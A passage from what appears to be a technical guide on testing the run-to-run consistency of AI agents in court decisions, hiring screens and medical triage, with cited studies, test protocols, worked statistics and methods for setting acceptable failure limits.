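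The three models were mostly unstable on different questions, and the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Something about the questions still seems to matter, because all three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated.

A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the model had weighed the arguments or interests. But the paper doesn't give the number of pairs, and a second expert might have been stricter.

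Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them (28%). A model at a high temperature isn't necessarily less consistent than a different model at zero.

### Weak points in the design

All 500 questions come from cases that divided a panel of judges, so the results are weak evidence about routine legal questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told o1 to present both sides with equal strength in the case summaries, which could make a lopsided case look balanced. A summary could also lean towards one side by accident, which they suggest as one reason why the models agreed with each other 70 to 79% of the time but with the real court only 46 to 54% of the time.

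In the reported results, GPT-4o and Claude matched the court slightly more often than chance, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. That margin is calculated as if each model's 10,000 answers were independent, but they come from only 500 questions. Accounting for this brings the margin closer to 4 points, which leaves all three models near what guessing would produce.

How the verdict was recorded may have added some variation. The first answer was often a long analysis, so the model named the winner in a second call. If the analysis was evenly balanced, the model might name different parties when given the same text twice. A tester can measure this variation by saving the analyses and repeating only the second call.

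Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used a single call that told the model to put the winner's name on the last line. They discarded only 0.15% of their trials. But the named winner sometimes contradicted the reasoning above it, so this method needs spot checks too.

### Newer models and the order of the parties

Newer models have replaced the three that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested. Suttle and Lillis partly followed up that work with 15 questions, five from the same US dataset and ten from split decisions in England and Wales and in Ireland. Language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 combinations of model and settings acted as judge.

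In one experiment, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 11 to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Of the 20 judges, three significantly favoured the party presented first and five favoured the party presented second.

Some of these changes would have happened without the swap, so Suttle and Lillis compared them with each judge's stability when given the facts but no arguments. But stability and reversal rates are on different scales. A stability of 92% means two runs disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on how the reversals are spread over the questions. The table converts the published stability scores into disagreement rates.

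| Judge | Winner changed after the swap | Two runs without arguments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |

The order of the parties probably affected Claude and GPT-5 nano, but chance alone could explain Gemini's result. The control is imperfect because the models decided its cases without arguments, which is a different task. A better control would repeat each trial with the same arguments in the same order.

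The quality of the arguments also affected who won. On average, the stronger of two advocates won 58 to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, that rose to between 63% and just over 90%. A judge should respond to a good argument, so this isn't inconsistency in itself, and Suttle and Lillis regard the question of how much influence is too much as political. A consistency test therefore has to use the same arguments in every run.

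### How the question is put

Lawyers and judges also use models more narrowly, to find out how ordinary people would understand a word in a contract or statute. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. They worded the question about each dispute in nine ways, for example asking whether the policyholder was covered, whether he was not covered, or whether the model agreed with a statement that he was covered.

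Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was this consistent on five of the 138 disputes. On another 63, its judgment differed under only one wording.

The result is less damning than it sounds, partly because most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Three of them gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question. One of the nine wordings also asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, which would confuse many people. Four of the wordings accounted for 67% of the minority judgments. Even without those four, the judgments were unanimous in only 33% of cases.

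Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, studied rewording on a larger scale in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found that models were highly sensitive to phrasing. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) recalculated his results in *Generative Gap Filling* and estimated that GPT-4.1's verdict would change on at most 3% of the paraphrases in two scenarios, 2 to 9% in a third, 28 to 52% in a fourth and 31 to 47% in the fifth.

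Arbel and Hoffman support using models in contract disputes, and their calculation makes the models look better than Choi's title does. The two accounts are compatible because rewording hardly matters in some disputes and nearly determines the outcome of others. An average over all five scenarios would therefore be misleading.

Choi's two methods of measuring confidence also gave conflicting results. For one scenario, the probabilities of the model's first token implied that at least 28% of paraphrases would change the verdict, while its stated confidence implied at most 3.5%. Counting the verdicts in complete answers is safer.

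In *United States v. Deleon*, the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether threatening someone with a gun counts as physically restraining them. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described repeatedly asking language models, "What is the ordinary meaning of physically restrained?" As he recognised, this is better than relying on a single answer, but it tests only how consistently a model defines the phrase. A model could give much the same definition every time and still give different answers about whether the gun threat meets it. A tester would need to ask about the facts of the case as well.

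Irrelevant facts can also influence a decision. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o different versions of a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges. The versions varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern.

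If sympathy is legally irrelevant, GPT-4o was the more consistent judge. But some lawyers would say mercy has a place in judging, in which case the sympathetic version is not a neutral variant.

### Sorting and preparing the questions

The protocol uses 50 settled and 50 contested questions from the area of law in which the agent will work. Five lawyers answer each question independently, without seeing the agent's answer. The tester classifies a question as settled if all five give the same answer for the same legal reason, and as contested if they disagree.

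Dissenting opinions are easier to obtain as evidence that a question is contested, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme rely on them, as do Suttle and Lillis. But the judges disagreed after reading the full briefs and record, so their disagreement doesn't prove that a five-paragraph summary is equally balanced.

A lawyer should check every summary against the original decision. For a sample of cases, two lawyers could each write a summary. If the agent's verdicts differ more between the two summaries than between repeated runs on the same summary, the choice of summary is affecting the result.

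Each question then gets four versions:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| Base | None |
| Order | The other party and its arguments come first |
| Names | The parties exchange names but keep their roles |
| Question | "Should the court allow the claim?" replaces "Which party should prevail?" |

The tester records the winner by role, such as landlord or tenant. Recording the winner by name would make every consistent decision look like a reversal in the third version. Settled questions also need a contrast variant.

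The agent answers each version at least 20 times, for a total of at least 8,000 runs, not counting the contrast variants. If it decides a question one way 90% of the time, there is an 88% chance that both verdicts will appear in 20 runs. If it decides one way 95% of the time, the chance is 64%.

An experiment by Suttle and Lillis shows why every run needs a fresh context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first made a decision without hearing from either side, and they then gave it an argument against that decision. The model switched sides in 11% of trials when the argument came in a new prompt, and in 55% when its earlier decision was still in the conversation.

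### A settled question

In US federal civil cases, a party normally has 30 days after judgment to file an appeal, or 60 days if the federal government is a party. Suppose one company sues another and loses. The court enters judgment on 2 June and the losing company files its appeal on 16 July, 44 days later. Nobody has asked for an extension or filed anything else that would change the deadline. The appeal is late, so the court should dismiss it.

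For the contrast variant, the opponent is a federal agency. The company now has 60 days, so the appeal can go ahead. An agent might produce these results:

| Version | Correct decision | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Dismiss | 20 of 20 |
| Order | Dismiss | 20 of 20 |
| Names | Dismiss | 19 of 20 |
| Question | Dismiss | 17 of 20 |
| Contrast: federal agency | Allow | 11 of 20 |

The agent is right in 95% of the runs in which the appeal is late, and someone who tested only the base version would find no errors. But it dismisses a valid appeal in nine of the 20 runs of the contrast variant, probably because it applies the more common 30-day limit. Since the legal question is settled, the tester should report all nine as errors and not take a majority vote over the 20 runs, which would hide them.

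### A contested question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme print one of their contested questions in full. A Colorado law denied certain criminal justice records to anyone who intended to use them for direct advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme wanted the records in order to write to people facing traffic and alcohol-related charges. They argued that the law violated their right to free speech. The state replied that it was protecting the privacy of people who had not been convicted.

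The answer depends partly on whether the restriction went further than the state's interest required. The agents found that it did in some runs and that it didn't in others. GPT-4o's 20 verdicts split 12 to 8, Claude's 11 to 9 and Gemini's 10 to 10. For a 12–8 split, the 95% confidence interval for how often the agent would reach the more common verdict is 36% to 81%.

All of those runs presented the state's arguments first. Swapping the order can reveal what lies behind an even split, as three imaginary agents show:

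| Agent | State wins when its arguments come first | State wins when they come second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| B | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 50% |
| C | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |

Agent A's verdict varies by chance. Agent C always finds for the side whose arguments come first, yet it would score 100% for stability in a test that used only one order. Agent B's verdict depends partly on chance and partly on order. The tester should report the split for every version, for example "the state won 14 of 20 runs when its arguments came first and 6 of 20 when they came second". Reporting only "the state should prevail" would hide the effects of both chance and order.

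Lawyers then review pairs of opposite answers to the same version. They check whether the cited cases exist and support the point, whether the facts in each answer match the summary, and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. If one answer fails these checks, an error at least partly caused the reversal, and the developer may be able to fix it. If both pass, the agent is choosing between defensible outcomes by chance, and better legal knowledge may not stop it. The tester should mix in some pairs with matching verdicts so that the lawyers don't search harder for errors in the opposite ones.

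### Whether a split shows that a case is close

An 11 to 9 split in an agent's decisions might usefully show a court that the case is finely balanced. Arbel and Hoffman make a version of this argument, saying that because people can measure a model's uncertainty, they can choose when to rely on the model and when to be sceptical. They would treat disagreement between models as a reason for ordinary scrutiny by the opposing parties. They also point out that people disagree with one another at least as much as models do.

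*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) uses disagreement among language models playing jurors as evidence that its 500 invented criminal cases are controversial. The models made 960 predictions for each case. On average, 64.5% of them were for the most common charge, and only three cases were unanimous. But the predictions came from 20 models and 12 juror profiles, with and without a statement from the defendant, so some of the disagreement must come from those differences rather than from the cases.

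Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest that a split between a model's runs is a poor measure of how close a case is. All of their questions had divided real judges, yet Claude gave the same verdict in all 20 runs on 89.4% of them. If splits measured closeness, the three models should also have been unstable on many more of the same questions.

Models can also largely agree on a question that divides experts, so a court that consulted only models might see little sign of the dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded answers to a Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules did not cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings. 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none consistently adopted the other.

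Variation in a model's answers can also be mistaken for a sign that the law is unclear. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) describes giving a model the same patent attorney exam question repeatedly at temperature 0.5. The question asked whether each of four statements was true, and the runs produced five different patterns of answers. At most one pattern can be right, so the variation shows that the model was unreliable.

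A split between runs is therefore a good reason to have a person look at the case, but a poor measure of how close the legal question is. Agreement between runs is even weaker evidence that a question is settled. The tester can check how far this applies to a particular agent by comparing its splits with the five lawyers' answers to every question. If the agent splits much more often on the questions that divided the lawyers, its splits are some evidence that a question is close.

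Asking several models instead of one helps less when they share the same errors. Arbel and Hoffman hid terms in real contracts and found that models predicted them correctly 88% of the time and lawyers 59%, but the models tended to make the same mistakes. They were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. A litigant with an unusual contract could therefore lose because a panel of models unanimously misread it.

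### What courts require

Official guidance mainly concerns who is responsible for a decision. The judiciary of England and Wales first published guidance in December 2023 that makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and doesn't recommend chatbots for legal analysis. The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges against delegating decisions in cases to AI. The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems that help courts apply the law. Judges responsible for the result have good reason to test an agent's consistency, but this responsibility doesn't determine how many test runs are enough.

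Some judges already consult models for narrower purposes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a District of Columbia Court of Appeals case about a dog left in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether this was harmful, to test what counts as common knowledge. According to Arbel and Hoffman, the majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT queries, which shows how easily each side can find an answer to quote.

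Courts have had little chance to rule on agents that make the decision itself. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award, alleging that the arbitrator had ChatGPT write parts of it. In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without considering the allegation.

Existing rules of evidence offer some protection. When a US federal court accepts a fact without proof, Rule 201(e) gives a party who asks in time the right to be heard on whether the court should accept it. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a judge who runs a contract through a model has in effect commissioned an expert nobody can cross-examine. They want the judge to tell the parties beforehand which model, version, prompt and settings the court will use, or to appoint a neutral expert. They also advise against using models to draft decisions.

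The judge should also disclose the number of runs and every verdict. Otherwise the parties can't tell whether the court asked the agent once, or asked it ten times and quoted the answer the court preferred.

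## A test protocol for hiring

A hiring agent usually scores each application against the job's requirements. A recruiter or software then invites either everyone above a cut-off score or the few highest scorers. HireVue's *Science-Based Matching Agent* (2026) describes a commercial example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes profiles of the candidate and the job, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores how well they fit. A slightly different profile could change the score, so a tester has to rerun the whole sequence, not just the scoring.

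### How a small difference becomes a rejection

Suppose an agent scores candidates from 0 to 100. A candidate's expected score is the average that the agent would give over unlimited runs. If expected scores have a standard deviation of 10 across candidates, and repeated scores of one candidate have a standard deviation of 4, then

reliability = 10² ÷ (10² + 4²) = 0.86

Even with an ICC of 0.86, which many testers would call good, decisions near a cut-off can vary between runs. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. A candidate with an expected score of 72 is half a standard deviation above the cut-off and falls below it in 31% of runs. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation to 4 ÷ √5, or 1.8, and the candidate then falls below the cut-off 13% of the time.

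| Expected score | Reaches 70 in one run | Reaches 70 on the average of five runs | Two single runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7% | under 0.1% | 12% |
| 68 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 72 | 69% | 87% | 43% |
| 76 | 93% | over 99.9% | 12% |

Many of the applicants who get an interview are this close to the cut-off, though most applicants are not. If expected scores follow a bell curve centred on 60, about 18% of applicants reach 70 in any one run, and 31% of those who pass one run fail the next. If the employer averages five runs each time, 15% of those who pass the first time fail the second.

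When a shortlist has a fixed number of places, a candidate's result also depends on random variation in the other candidates' scores. When two candidates' expected scores are 2 points apart, the one with the lower expected score ranks higher in 36% of runs.

### Repeated scoring of real CVs

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) used four models to score 572 real CVs seven times each. The CVs came from 11 occupations, with one job and 41 to 65 applicants in each. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are general language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing text. Each model rated every CV separately on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 100.

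They then averaged each CV's seven scores and took the top five for each job as a reference shortlist. The last column shows the average number of these candidates who missed the top five in a single run.

| Model | ICC | Standard deviation of one CV's scores | Reference candidates who missed the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| JEV | 0.999 | 0.50 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.987 | 1.43 | 18.3% |
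| GPT-6 Luna | 0.942 | 4.11 | 29.6% |

In a typical run of GPT-6.1 Sol, about 10 of the 55 reference candidates lost their place on the shortlist, despite a nearly perfect ICC of 0.987. Two single runs would probably differ even more, because the reference shortlist averages out much of the noise. The ICC can be high even when the shortlist changes, since a varied pool of applicants raises it and the shortlist depends on a few close scores near the top.

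Ul Haq and colleagues attribute part of the instability to ties at the cut-off, since the two GPT models used fewer distinct scores. Interview scoring has a similar problem. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), a preprint that collected 4,600 ratings from nine models, found that a five-point scale worked like one with about two categories. When many candidates tie, the tie-breaking rule determines the shortlist, so the tester should record whether it favours, for example, people who applied early.

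Models from 2025 also differed widely. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), 13 model variants rated the same résumés repeatedly. The standard deviation of the scores was close to 0% of the average for some variants, but it reached 29.5% for one Gemini variant on an underqualified applicant's résumé. A low average makes this percentage larger, so that applicant may still have had little chance of an interview.

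Human interviewers are also inconsistent. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports that a set of agents, each scoring one criterion, matched the reliability of human experts. An employer should have recruiters score some of the same applications twice before concluding that an agent is less consistent than the recruiters.

### Layout, wording and names

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each candidate's résumé. The original used bullet points. The other four added redundant summaries, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI writing tool might, or imitated the jumbled text that file conversion can produce. Software checked that every version kept the same facts.

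Six small open models scored each résumé separately. The researchers then compared pairs of candidates for the same job and recorded which one scored higher. Changing the presentation changed this result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B picked the stronger candidate most often, 78% of the time, but its results still changed in 30% of comparisons.

These rates overstate how often a stronger candidate would lose out, because some pairs were equally qualified and a change from a tie to a narrow lead counted as a reversal. Chen and Xiao also don't report repeated scores of the same résumé, so some of the changes could be due to chance. A keyword-matching program changed its results in 4% of comparisons but picked the stronger candidate only about half the time.

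The wording of an interview answer can also affect an agent's decision. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to write standard, conversational and concise versions of fictional interview answers. One answer explained how to investigate duplicate orders in a shop's software. An agent advanced one version and rejected the other two, although Alsayed intended all three to contain the same evidence.

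Alsayed also tested a rule that withheld a decision unless all three wordings led to the same one. In the final test, the rule withheld 11 decisions, 10 of which matched the reference answers. Disagreement between wordings was therefore a poor sign of error in that test, though the reference answers came from an AI-assisted process and may be wrong. The same process classified only 46 of 72 groups of rewordings as keeping their meaning, which is a good reason to have people check the rewordings.

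In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they sent employers fictitious résumés with either white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Ul Haq and colleagues adapted this method by adding one line to each CV that gave either a name or the applicant's gender, ethnicity or origin.

| Model | Top-five candidates who dropped out after the added line | Reference candidates who missed the top five in a rerun |
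|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.5–50.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7–14.8% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.0–8.2% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 11.8–23.5% | 0.0% |

For the two GPT models, adding a line changed the shortlist about as much as rerunning the model did, or less. An auditor who ran each version once could mistake variation between runs for discrimination, or miss discrimination because of it. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers rescored one candidate at a time after adding a line but rescored the whole pool in each rerun. A better control would rescore one unchanged CV and keep the other candidates' scores fixed.

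Laya always gave the same CV the same score, but adding a single line to a CV often lost the candidate a place. Because JEV's scores varied little, the researchers could detect very small differences between groups, of at most 0.37 points out of 100. They found no significant differences in average score or rank for the GPT models, but Luna's scores varied eight times as much as JEV's, so differences that small would be hard to detect.

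### The protocol

The test uses 300 past applications, 60 for each of five jobs, and the agent scores each one ten times. The tester then picks 100 of them, mostly near the cut-off, and writes five changed versions of each. For a payroll job, the versions might be:

| Version | Change | Effect it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Plain text replaces a two-column page | None |
| Wording | Full sentences replace bullet points | None |
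| Name | Another name replaces the applicant's | None |
| Contrast: weaker | One year of payroll experience instead of four | Lower score |
| Contrast: stronger | The applicant also holds the certificate that the employer prefers | Higher score |

Several recruiters first confirm these labels without seeing the agent's scores. A change in wording is relevant if the job requires good writing. The tester should use many names for each group, because a name can also suggest age or social class. The tester should also compare CVs that have different names, rather than comparing a CV that has a name with one that doesn't.

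Running each version ten times takes 8,000 runs in total. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues estimate, that would cost about $6 with GPT-6 Luna or $77 with GPT-6.1 Sol, although an agent that takes several steps would cost more. The recruiters' time will probably be the larger expense.

If the agent reads several applications together, the tester shuffles their order in every run. In half the runs, the tester also replaces a third of the other applicants. Replacing applicants can justifiably change someone's rank, but it should not change which of two remaining applicants ranks higher.

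The pool should include some equally qualified applicants as well as contrast variants. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate, and that models did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified. An agent that has to rank everyone will place one of two equally qualified candidates above the other, even if their order changes with every run.

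To report how much the shortlist changes, the tester calculates

overlap = candidates on both shortlists ÷ places on the shortlist

for every pair of runs and averages the results. Two random shortlists of 5 from 60 applicants overlap by 8% on average, so the report should give that figure for comparison.

The tester also reports how often two runs put an applicant on different sides of the cut-off, both for all applicants and for those within 5 points of it. In the worked example, this happens to 11% of all applicants but to more than a third of those near the cut-off.

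Professional standards support both kinds of check. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the main US standards for testing, describes giving people the same test again after a short time and measuring how much each person's score varies. The standards also call for the percentage of people who would get the same classification both times.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the US professional body for occupational psychologists, applied similar principles to AI-based assessments in its 2023 recommendations. It says these assessments should score the same person consistently each time, relate clearly to the job, predict performance accurately and be fair. It also asks developers to document how they built and scored the assessment.

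### Whether the scores predict job performance

A perfectly consistent score can be useless. Ul Haq and colleagues tested the same four models on 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, each labelled as fitting or not. Given one fitting pair and one unfitting pair, Laya scored the fitting one higher only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The other three models did so 63 to 65% of the time. The labels show only whether a CV suits a job description, not how well the person would do the job.

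To test that, an employer can have the agent score the original applications of current staff, then compare those scores with later performance ratings from managers who haven't seen the scores. If the true correlation is 0.3, the employer needs about 85 employees for an 80% chance of detecting it. The correlation among staff is usually lower than it would be among all applicants, because the employer never hired the people with the weakest applications.

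Noise in the scores weakens the correlation too, but often only slightly:

observed correlation = correlation without noise × √reliability

At a reliability of 0.86, a true correlation of 0.40 between score and performance would appear as 0.37. More runs can correct that small loss, but they cannot make a score predict performance if it measures the wrong thing.

*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* used a chatbot to interview people and found some evidence that a language model's scores help predict work-related outcomes beyond what personality questionnaires reveal. Short answers with little context limited the scores' accuracy, so scores may be noisier for a group of applicants that tends to write less.

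### Why a group audit can pass

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer may have to show that the test is valid for the job. In an executive order of April 2025, the president told agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

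New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no pass mark.

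Neither rule requires anyone to score the same applicant twice. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and an agent picks 20% of each group at random:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in the first run | 200 | 200 |
| Selected in the second run | 200 | 200 |
| Selected in both runs | 40 | 40 |

The selection rates are equal in both runs, so the agent passes the four-fifths rule. Yet 80% of the people it selected in the first run would not be selected in the second. The 1978 guidelines don't require an employer to validate a test that has no adverse impact, so the employer might never find out that the agent ignores qualifications.

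*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports a milder case. Two runs of GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records for a literature review and kept similar totals, 493 and 509, but reached different decisions on 94 records.

A group audit can also miss that scores are noisier for one group. For example, groups A and B could have the same distribution of expected scores, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, while repeated scores for the same candidate vary twice as much in group B.

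| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one applicant's scores | 4 | 8 |
| Applicants who reach 70 | 18% | 22% |
| Chance that an applicant with an expected score of 75 fails | 11% | 27% |
| Chance that an applicant with an expected score of 65 passes | 11% | 27% |

Group A's selection rate is 81% of group B's, so the agent passes the four-fifths rule, and group B appears to have a slight advantage. But strong applicants from group B fail two and a half times as often as equally strong applicants from group A. These failures don't show in the selection rate because more of the weaker applicants from group B pass. To detect this, the tester has to compare how much repeated scores vary in each group.

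### The same arbitrary rule at every employer

Making an agent more consistent can make its mistakes harder for applicants to avoid. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer does not usually wrong the applicant, who can apply elsewhere. They worry more about many employers using the same arbitrary rule, because it can shut the same people out of a large part of the job market.

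Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of qualified applicants arbitrarily. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one agent that makes the same decision every time, all ten reject the same 30% of qualified applicants. A noisy agent would give some of these applicants a chance at another employer.

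The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, a current lawsuit, alleges discrimination. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, which many employers use, and got none. Prabhune and colleagues cite the case as an example of legal risk. It concerns alleged bias, not random variation, but it shows how many of one person's applications can depend on one company's system.

Creel and Hellman's argument is a strong objection to judging a hiring agent by its stability alone, but a weaker defence of noise, because random variation spreads only some of the errors across different applicants. If an agent gives low scores to two-column résumés, an applicant who uses that layout will be at a disadvantage with every employer, however much the scores vary between runs. A supplier with many clients should therefore check how many qualified applicants its agent rejects for every client,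 as well as measuring the agent's consistency for each client.

### How an announced lottery differs from hidden noise

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue that always giving something scarce, such as a job, to the person with the highest predicted score can ignore other people's claims to it. Predictions are also uncertain, so a small lead may not reflect a real difference. A lottery can respect more of these claims, and it can be weighted to give people with stronger claims better odds.

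With hidden noise, who gets a place also depends partly on chance, and the process can satisfy the Dwork rule if equivalent applicants have the same probability of passing. But no one chose those probabilities. In the worked example, an applicant with an expected score of 76 fails 7% of the time and one with an expected score of 64 passes 7% of the time, and the employer has no reason to want either result.

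An employer that announces a lottery decides who enters and what their odds are, and can explain both. Applicants know that luck played a part, so those who lose don't have to see the rejection as a judgement of their ability. The employer also draws once and keeps a record, whereas a recruiter using a noisy agent could rerun the scoring until a favourite passed, and the final score would look like an ordinary assessment.

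An employer could combine the two approaches by averaging each application's scores over five runs and holding a lottery only among applicants near the cut-off. In the worked example, the average has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the employer might treat everyone within 3.5 points of the cut-off as tied. If 12 people fall in that range and 4 places remain, each has a one-in-three chance of getting one.

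The main drawback of equal odds is that an applicant near the top of the range is probably somewhat better than one near the bottom but has the same chance of being picked. Weighted odds would reduce this problem but would be harder to explain to applicants. A lottery also can't help someone whose score is 10 points too low because of their résumé's layout if that score keeps them out of the draw. The employer therefore still needs to test neutral variants and check that the scores predict performance.

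## Setting limits and acting on a failed test

A 3% reversal rate may be acceptable for one agent and far too high for another, depending on how much harm a reversal does, how many cases the agent handles, how well people do the same work and whether anyone reviews the agent's decisions.

### From tolerated harm to a maximum rate

Suppose a triage agent handles 20,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 need emergency care. A harmful reversal occurs when random variation between runs leads the agent to label one of these 1,000 patients "routine" or "self-care". The hospital decides to tolerate at most two harmful reversals a year. It can't set the limit at zero because no finite test can rule out every failure.

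A nurse reviews the agent's decisions and corrects three quarters of the dangerous ones. Then

maximum rate = tolerated harmful reversals ÷ (emergencies × share the reviewer misses)

which is 2 ÷ (1,000 × 0.25), or 0.8% of emergencies. Without the nurse, it would be 0.2%.

The hospital divides by the number of emergencies because only emergency patients can suffer this kind of reversal. Dividing by all 20,000 patients would give a limit of 0.04%. Testing that limit would take about 7,500 runs, and 95% of them would be on patients who don't need emergency care.

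The hospital also has to measure how many dangerous answers the nurse catches, for example by adding invented patients with dangerous ratings to the nurse's list. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers often accept persuasive wrong answers, so a guess at that number will probably be too high.

Clinicians' error rate without the agent can justify a stricter or looser limit. At the 0.8% limit, 0.2% of emergencies would get past both the agent and the nurse. If clinicians working without the agent make the same mistake in 0.1% of emergencies, the agent would double the harm, so the hospital should halve its limit to 0.4%. If they make it in 1%, even an agent slightly over the limit would protect patients better than the clinicians, and the hospital could reasonably raise the limit.

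Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent should meet stricter requirements the more independently it works. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, but it is not suitable for work where its output takes effect without a check.

An employer can calculate a limit the same way. If it receives 5,000 applications a year and accepts that 100 applicants might get a different result on a second run, the limit is 2%. The hiring agent in the earlier worked example would fail, because 11% of applicants got a different result. Averaging five runs would reduce that to about 5%, which is still too high.

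### Clean runs needed to show it

To show with 95% confidence that the triage agent's failure rate is below 0.8%, the tester needs 373 runs without a failure, since 0.992³⁷³ is about 0.05. Without the nurse, the limit would be 0.2%, and the tester would need 1,497 such runs. Each run should use a different, randomly chosen emergency.

A tester can't tell from a single run whether a dangerously low rating is a reversal or the agent's usual decision, so both count as failures. This makes the test stricter, but the patient is in equal danger either way.

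An agent can meet the limit and still fail the test by bad luck. A longer test that allows one failure reduces this risk:

| Agent's true failure rate | Passes with no failures in 373 runs | Passes with at most one failure in 592 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 22% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 69% | 88% |

Milder reversals are common enough to measure directly. If the hospital allows 5% of pairs of runs to disagree and the test has a margin of error of 2 percentage points, the agent passes when 3% or fewer of the tested pairs disagree.

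### Why the limit comes before the test

The tester has to choose between the two tests in the table before starting. If the tester starts the shorter one, sees a single failure and then switches to the longer one, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.8% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Changing the limit afterwards is worse, because a supplier that knows its agent failed 1.1% of the time can nearly always find an argument for a limit of 1.2%.

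Failure also has to be defined in advance. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies methods from the engineering of machines and software to AI. It recommends writing down what counts as a failure, and the conditions the system will work under, before giving the system more autonomy.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. They also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, so passing should be necessary for use but not sufficient.

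### Why severe failures need their own limit

An average can hide a few disastrous failures behind many harmless ones. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

safety = 1 − (share of runs that break a rule × average severity of those runs)

with a severity of 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits serious violations in 1% of runs. If a serious violation means sending a heart attack patient home, a hospital could accept only the first agent.

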